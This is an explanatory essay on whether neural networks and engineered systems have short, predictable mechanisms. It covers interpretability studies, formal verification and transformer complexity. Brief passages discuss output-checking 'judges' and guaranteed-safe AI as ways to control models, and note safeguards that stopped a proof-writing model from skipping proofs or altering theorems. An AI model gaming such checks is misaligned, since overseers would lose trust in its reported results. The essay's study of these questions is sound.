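The best-known example is a network that does modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The dimensions they give imply about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking".

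The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching identity gives sin(w(a + b)). Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from the same kind of identity. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.

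For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, a number's position on the circle, in 113ths of a turn, is 14 times the number, modulo 113. So 100 is at position 44 and 50 is at position 22. These positions add up to 66, which is also the position of 37. The identity for the cosine of a sum gives −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94, or about −0.86, which is the cosine of position 66.

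One frequency isn't enough, because the number 45 is at position 65, right beside the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five have equal weight, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
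| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing the outputs of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple expressions in sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with that sum also reduced the loss, so the other 5% seems to be mostly noise.

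Evidence for a mechanism is rarely stronger than this. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives formulas for the weights of an even simpler network that solves such problems. However, the networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiments did not grok without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, or some other form of regularisation. Without regularisation, a network can fit all its training pairs and never reach the short mechanism.

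The function the trained network computes is even simpler than its trigonometric mechanism, so anyone can predict the network's output by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is above 112.

### Different mechanisms for the same task

Knowing a network's task isn't enough to identify the mechanism it has learned. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, called the Clock, and others used one that nobody had described before, called the Pizza.

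The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both equal 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. That step requires absolute values, which are easy to build from rectified linear units, while the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

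The Pizza fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles still had perfect accuracy.

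Networks with standard attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with attention fixed at a constant learned the Pizza. The usual method changed abruptly as the strength of attention and the width of the network varied. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza at once, and others used more complicated methods that didn't involve circles.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) instead argues for a single abstract algorithm. Both views could be right, since procedures that differ in detail can share the same outline. But a developer who has explained one network neuron by neuron can't assume that the explanation applies to the next one.

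### Extracting programs automatically

All this took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated it for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running record in a few internal numbers. For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest network that made no mistakes. Their software looks for regular spacing in the values each of the network's internal numbers takes. If a number only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the software can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then tabulates how the relabelled numbers change at each step, searches for a short formula that fits the table, and writes the result as Python code.

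When the network added binary numbers, its internal states formed four clusters, which represented the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The resulting program adds column by column and carries. The researchers also proved that it adds any binary numbers correctly.

The extraction method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from example inputs and outputs, solved 30 but failed on 13 that the extraction method solved.

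The 52% is a poor estimate of how often networks contain short mechanisms, and it could be too high or too low. Michaud and colleagues chose simple tasks and dropped those that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, which makes success more likely. But many of the failures were due to the extraction method. It couldn't recover a program for finding the largest number so far, which takes one line of code. In other cases, the search for a formula failed because a few entries in the table were wrong, or the network had stored information in continuous values instead of whole numbers.

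One success is especially relevant to Wolfram's argument. A network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without a clean-up stage, the software produced a program that updated five variables using constants such as 190, 472 and 480, for no obvious reason. With the clean-up stage, which rewrites the internal numbers in more convenient coordinates, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Someone who saw only the first version might well have concluded that training had found a strange computation that happened to work.

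This shows that a disorderly appearance is weak evidence about ordinary neural networks. It doesn't refute Wolfram's account of his rule arrays, whose cells are already 0 or 1 and need no such rewriting.

### Arithmetic in language models

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can have quite readable mechanisms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Quirke and Barez's finding that such models split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams for different digits. Large language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and their mechanisms for it seem less tidy.

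In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues traced much of this ability to neurons that each follow a rule of thumb. For 47 + 36, one neuron might boost answers between 80 and 90 and another those ending in 3. Together they pick out 83. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles, and argued that the models add with a version of the Clock.

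These accounts may be partly compatible, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 3 responds to a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and a position on a circle can repeat in the same way. But the explanations differ in length. A trigonometric method can be stated in a few lines, whereas a collection of rules of thumb may be as long as the list of neurons involved.

### Training models to be readable

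In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get shorter mechanisms by changing how language models train. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

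The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

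The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. With the rest of the model frozen, this circuit did the task almost perfectly, and deleting it from the intact model severely damaged performance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the same two brackets are among 20 tokens, the average is only 0.1, and we would expect the model to mistakenly close only one.

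These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made it. This is the most encouraging result for the reply to Wolfram, because the researchers used a short description of the mechanism to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

However, the descriptions are less complete than they look. The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. Their drawing of the bracket circuit shows four connections, but the components in it have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the drawing have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

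Readable models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models to ever match the most capable ordinary ones.

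Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They call these results preliminary.

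A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can play different roles in different circuits, and understanding every weight isn't enough to predict what the whole network will do, as the small network that runs Rule 30 shows. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is part of the same effort to find circuits with less computation.

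### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the search for such mechanisms is largely a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak connections. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

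Their central argument is that an advanced model is probably too complex for a short explanation to capture. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary can cover the main patterns but will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

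They also point to the field's record. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the field, describes early success with artificially simple models, followed by confusion by 2024–2025.

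The argument about length is persuasive against the idea that one paragraph could completely explain a large model. It even fits the modular addition network, which has a short explanation and could be replaced by a line of code. But it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour inside a large model. The mechanism could also be smaller than the weights, since some weights are redundant and some store facts. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Researchers did use the bracket circuit to predict an unusual failure, but the task was very simple.

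Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and report using this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack. They are in effect looking for a coarse-grained description, and they don't claim that large models are unpredictable. *The limited upside of interpretability* takes a similar position but argues explicitly from irreducibility. It argues that running a complex agent in its environment is generally the most efficient way to predict it, though coarse models have a realistic chance of making reliable predictions.

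Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this kind of scepticism, though he doesn't name Hendrycks and Hiscott. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. This is a weak reply to Wolfram, because Rule 30 is also closed, deterministic and designed by a person. Interpretability researchers' real advantage over biologists is that they can record every value in a network and change any part of it, as Nanda and colleagues did.

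Potts says that interpretability hasn't yet come close to making AI safer. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he says, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### How far short mechanisms extend

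Researchers have explained whole networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights, and single behaviours in sparse models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. In ordinary models with billions of weights, they have partial accounts of narrow skills such as addition. The larger models have also learned far more tasks, and the evidence suggests that the tasks, more than the size, make them hard to explain. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same mechanism when they added layers, and Gao and colleagues' wider models had smaller circuits for the same number of nonzero weights.

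Even if every skill of a language model had a short mechanism, a full account would be a very long list. A researcher who spent one working day on each of a million circuits would need about 4,000 years. Software could do much of this work and search the list for a particular behaviour. Still, like the catalogue of patterns that networks seem to learn for Rule 54, the list might be useful for prediction but far too long for anyone to grasp.

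The tasks researchers have explained are also a biased sample. Modular addition, binary addition and matching quotation marks all had short algorithms before anyone trained a network on them. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. The Pizza method is a modest counterexample, since a network found a short method that the researchers didn't know, though for a task that people could already do in one line.

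The behaviours that worry people most, such as deception, are more like recognising pedestrians than adding numbers. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models to match ordinary ones on narrow areas of behaviour, including deception, refusal and goal-seeking. That would test the reply to Wolfram much better than another arithmetic task would.

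## Are engineered systems built to be predictable?

Training keeps whatever mechanism gives the right answers, but an engineer can reject a design because nobody could tell what it would do. Engineers have practical reasons to prefer predictable designs, since they have to test a product, repair it, and divide the work among people who don't know the details of each other's parts. If they mostly keep designs whose behavior can be worked out by a shortcut, engineered systems should be more reducible than programs picked at random.

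### Rooms and watches

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of why complex systems can still be manageable. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. Each module then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through aggregates, such as averages.

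His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. With ten rooms of 20 cubicles, ten temperatures replace 200. This is a coarse-graining, and the architect in effect chose the blocks. Rule 30 can't be divided into blocks this way, because each cell depends on its neighbours at least as strongly as on itself.

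Simon also tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus stops to answer the phone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and makes a watch from ten larger groups. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

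Suppose the phone rings with a probability of 1% each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million. Hora finishes an assembly with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon estimates that a watch takes Tempus about 4,000 times as long. That is about twice too high, because it charges Hora for five parts per attempt, although most of his attempts succeed and use all ten. The average number of parts a watchmaker must add before n in a row go in without interruption is:

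[(1 − p)^−n − 1] / p

With p = 0.01, this gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 (111 × 10.6) for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

Arithmetic similar to the parable's applies to checking things as well as building them. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who can only test complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. Similarly, when engineers can test modules separately, the total number of tests is the sum of the numbers for each module rather than their product.

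Near-decomposability limits how quickly trouble spreads between modules, but not how hard it is to predict what happens inside one. Simon also notes an exception that matters for engineering. Consumption in an economy is strongly linked to most of the other parts, so the modules are less separate than they look.

### Rice's theorem and the reply

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to rule out guarantees altogether. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

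*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which turns any such procedure into a solution to Turing's halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program outputs 0 on at least one input. A program Z that always outputs 0 has this property, and a program that never outputs anything lacks it. Given any program X and input w, we can write a new program that runs X on w, discards the result, and then does what Z does. The new program behaves exactly like Z if X halts on w, and never outputs anything if X runs forever. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore show whether X halts on w, which no procedure can do in general. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property.

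Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They imagine a "judge", a program that marks each output of a model as acceptable or not, and conclude that nobody can decide for an arbitrary model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. But they add that engineers need guarantees only for the programs they choose to write. Engineers can build infinitely many programs with a guarantee by starting from components they have proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve that property.

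The reply succeeds against Rice's theorem, which doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network anyway. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so one could check it on all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. But for 1,000-bit inputs, that would take about 10³⁰¹ checks. The obstacle is the amount of computation, so the question is again whether there is a shortcut.

### How restrictions buy guarantees

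Programmers of safety-critical systems often restrict how they write code so that analysts can predict its behavior without running it on every input. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for such code, one of which requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its number of iterations. With that limit, an analyst can calculate a worst-case execution time, a bound on how long the code can take on any input. If a loop handles at most 64 sensor readings and each takes at most 50 processor cycles, the loop takes at most 3,200 cycles, or 32 microseconds on a 100-megahertz processor. The analyst has to assume that a memory access is slow unless it is certain to be fast, so the bound may be well above any measured time.

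These restrictions limit how long a program can run, but they don't make its output predictable. A program that runs Rule 30 for 1,000 steps on a row of fixed length obeys the rule about loops and has a known worst-case time, but there is no known shortcut for computing its output.

To guarantee something about the output, programmers look for a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For example, when Rule 30 starts from one black cell, every cell more than t places from the centre is white after t steps. Each step preserves this because a cell's next colour depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, and three white cells always produce a white one, so a few lines of proof cover every future row.

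The seL4 kernel shows how far engineers can take this method. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and decides what each program may access. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and about 12 of those were spent verifying the kernel itself.

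The proof shows that the C code always follows a more abstract specification, whatever requests programs make. The team made the proof easier by allowing interruptions only at a few chosen points in the kernel. Even so, it has about 27 lines for each verified line of C, and no team member could keep all of it in mind. So a system can be predictable without having a short explanation. The proof also needs updating as the kernel changes, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe doing this for almost a decade.

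Independent tests provide some evidence that such proofs work. The seL4 project cites tests of C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. After about six processor-years, Csmith had found no case in which the latest version of CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, produced wrong code. It found such errors in every other compiler tested. But the project also advises anyone worried about its proof to worry instead about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems.

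### A cloud outage

Most engineered systems have no such proof, and components that work individually can fail when combined. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, disrupted its services in Northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintains the internet address records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend.

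One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that a single breakdown can't stop updates. The failure happened in this order:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started applying it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor applied one of these and started a clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one just applied.
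3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its own.
4. The clean-up deleted this old plan, although it was now the active one. DynamoDB's main address record for the region was left empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

Checking for newer plans, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are each reasonable precautions on their own, and running several Enactors is a standard defence against breakdowns.

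Engineers restored the records by hand after about two and a half hours, but by then the failure had spread to other systems. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a "lease" on each one. By the time DynamoDB came back, so many leases had run out that attempts to renew them timed out before finishing and were queued again. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers eventually slowed incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

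Nothing in this sequence required irreducible computation. Younas (2025) reproduced the original fault with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified design. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) then modeled two Enactors, each of which receives a plan, applies it and cleans up. The checker found a sequence in which one Enactor finishes two plans while the other is still on its first. Ignoring the Planner, the slow Enactor's three steps can be interleaved with the fast one's six in only 84 ways, which a computer can check instantly.

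An earlier draft of Demirbas's model treated each Enactor's work as one indivisible action, and the fault disappeared. The outage is therefore evidence that this coarse description left out an important interaction, not that the process has no shortcut. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, though. An engineer who doesn't know where the fault is would have to choose which of many components to model, and in how much detail. In a message quoted in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Markus Kuppe points out that Amazon had already used model checking on DynamoDB's core system for copying data, but the fault was in the address records.

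The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a less clear case, because not all the components were sound. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. Operators had damped oscillations in the grid, but doing so raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Many wind and solar plants couldn't adjust to voltage, and equipment that could have lowered it had to be switched by hand. Generators then disconnected one after another, each pushing the voltage higher, and the peninsula lost its connection to France and Morocco within about 24 seconds. Some generators and many protection settings had also departed from the requirements.

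### Replacing networks with proven code

If verified software is predictable, one way to make AI predictable is to turn it into verified software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose this for the most powerful AI systems. They argue that neural networks are valuable because of how well they learn, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Their plan has four steps:

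1. Use AI to discover the algorithms and knowledge.
2. Write a specification of what the code must and must not do, with people in charge.
3. Have AI write code that meets it.
4. Have AI write a proof that the code meets it.

Secure hardware would then run only programs that have a valid proof. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker that is only 300 lines long.

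They write that language models "aren't irreducible blobs" and hope that interpretability research will extract the models' algorithms. So far, automatic extraction has worked only on small networks. They also expect that the finished systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings "appear far too messy" to verify easily. They thereby concede a good deal to Wolfram, since their plan makes AI predictable by replacing the trained network.

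They defend the plan partly by arguing that computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, the property must have a violation. Even if this is right, the proof may amount to a list of every state. Proving what an irreducible process will do could take about as much work as running it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a broader family of approaches. Each needs a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

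This kind of caution can get around irreducibility in the environment. Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres from a crowd and can drift with the wind for up to two seconds before correcting its course. If the world model allows any wind up to 15 metres per second, aiming to stay 80 metres away keeps the drone safe without forecasting the gusts. The guarantee fails if the wind is stronger.

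Critics reply that the specification and the world model are the hard part. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a realistic general AI safe under reasonable assumptions about its environment, and warned that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. The problem with the environment is serious, though a revision of physics seems a remote worry. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to reject any design that lacks a proof that it is safe for humans. Such a proof would need a formal model of what an unfamiliar molecule does in a human body, which is far harder to write than a rule that nobody may log in without a password.

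One can also keep the network and check its outputs. Melo and colleagues use a judge that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works however complex the network is, but they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Approving each output also doesn't guarantee that the result of an agent's many steps will be acceptable.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

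Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about proofs has held up well. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) reported that a small language model could prove 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection. But a month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave an example of a seL4 theorem that people had proved in three steps but language models couldn't prove, even after several rounds of error messages.

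By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had much stronger results on another project, reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, one theorem at a time and up to 30 attempts at each. A proof checker returned the exact error after each failed attempt, and other checks stopped the model from skipping a proof or altering the theorem. The model proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, mostly on easier material.

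People had already written the statements of these theorems, and the original proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of those proofs in training. A test on 72 theorems that nobody had yet translated into Lean, another proof language, reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, since the original proofs were available. Still, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a checkable proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. The labour that seL4 required is no longer a good guide to how much work a proof needs.

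Verified software is entering use more slowly. Yao (2026) says in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that it is still so expensive to write that it is rare in production. Slides from Lean (2026) describe verified code in an AWS privacy service and an effort to verify Microsoft's main cryptographic library.

As proofs become easier to produce, the work shifts to deciding what to prove, because a valid proof can show that a program meets a mistaken specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude needed little help with proofs, but that people may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to confirm that the statements about a cryptographic protocol mean what they should. *VeriBench* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had almost reached the top score on one test of verified programming,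 and that some benchmark specifications contained mistakes.

Errors can also lie outside the model that a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software that runs Lean programs. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, which jmason.ie (2026) calls the more remarkable result. It is easy to define what the model should cover for a compression program, but the model for an AI system that acts in the world has to include people, and nobody has written a specification of people that a proof could use.

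## What changes when a model's output is fed back into it?

Most of the evidence so far concerns a network that reads an input once and gives an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An agent is a language model in a longer loop, where it can also call tools, such as a web search or a command on a computer, and read the results before it continues.

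### How much one pass can do

One pass through a transformer's layers produces one token. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer before it. A longer input adds parallel work but no layers, so a model with 80 layers has the same serial depth whether the input is a sentence or a book.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that this puts transformers in a complexity class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with a number of logic gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Besides And, Or and Not gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A machine with enough processors could therefore solve these problems in a fixed time, however long the input.

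TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing very large numbers. Complexity theorists believe it excludes some tasks that look easier, such as tracking a process with a few dozen states through a long input. Nobody has proved this, so most claims about what a single pass can't do are conditional on it.

The proof allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow slowly with the length of the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. A fixed-precision network can't tell whether a long enough string has an odd number of 1s. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that essentially all known results for transformers that answer without intermediate steps place them inside TC⁰.

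### Shuffling five cards

Suppose five cards lie in a row, and a shuffle is a list of the places from which to take the new first card, second card and so on. Shuffle A is 2 1 3 4 5, which swaps the first two cards. Shuffle B is 2 3 4 5 1, which moves the first card to the end. Starting from 1 2 3 4 5, the sequence A, B, A, B gives these rows:

| Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| A | 2 1 3 4 5 |
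| B | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| A | 3 1 4 5 2 |
| B | 1 4 5 2 3 |

The order matters, because B followed by A gives 3 2 4 5 1 instead of 1 3 4 5 2. Finding the result of 1,000 shuffles therefore seems to take 1,000 steps in sequence.

It doesn't, because one can combine neighbouring shuffles first. A followed by B is the same as the single shuffle 1 3 4 5 2, and applying that twice gives 1 4 5 2 3, as in the table. Combining 1,000 shuffles in pairs leaves 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) shows that a transformer can do a related task this way, with about one layer per round.

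Pairing reduces the serial depth from 1,000 to ten, but both methods combine shuffles 999 times, so the total work is the same. Any method must read the whole list, and combining the shuffles takes little more work than that. If the list repeats a single shuffle, a shortcut can reduce the total work. For example, five Bs restore the original order, so a million Bs also restore it, because a million is a multiple of five.

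The number of rounds still grows with the list, reaching 20 for a million shuffles, while the number of layers in a transformer stays fixed. If TC⁰ is as limited as theorists believe, every transformer that answers at once will fail on a long enough list. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Transformers that wrote down the row after each shuffle solved the task.

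To test whether the written rows helped only by giving the networks more to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to output the same intermediate rows without feeding them back in. These networks did much worse, so the improvement came from feeding the rows back in.

### What written steps add

Writing a token and reading it back moves a result from the top layer to the bottom one, where a new pass can build on it. A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can go through 800,000 layers in sequence. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of two earlier gates, combines them and writes the result.

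Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do with an input of length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also any process with a fixed number of states, such as the card task |
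| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Feeding a model's output back into it for a few steps adds little to what it can compute, because a parallel machine can try every possible sequence of outputs at once. Ten yes-or-no outputs have only 1,024 possible sequences, but 1,000 have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to try.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The constructions also assume idealised attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. With no limit on written steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, so Rice's theorem applies to the unlimited loop, though not to a single pass. Real agents have a limit, but it is far too high for anyone to check every possible run.

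### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues claim that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They compare this to sudoku. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

They call a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The card task isn't inherently serial, since pairing solves it in logarithmic depth. They propose four kinds of problem that are: predicting cellular automata, following many interacting bodies, making a sequence of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

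The theoretical case for irreducibility is strongest for cellular automata and moving bodies. Rule 110 and idealised billiard balls can both carry out any computation, so predicting them in general is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. The conclusion that there is no shortcut still depends on the unproved belief that some of those problems can't be solved much faster in parallel.

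The experimental evidence comes from other groups' data:

- Programs play the board game Hex better when they search more positions.
- In a test of controlling a simulated humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 neurons beat one with four layers of 4,096, although the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many weights.
- On mathematics tests, longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among several chains with the same total number of tokens.

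The Hex result is weak evidence because searching more positions also increases the total work. The other two comparisons are better evidence because the losing side had at least as much computation. But most school mathematics questions take fewer than ten steps, so a network with dozens of layers might answer many of them in one pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the worst cases, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough in practice.

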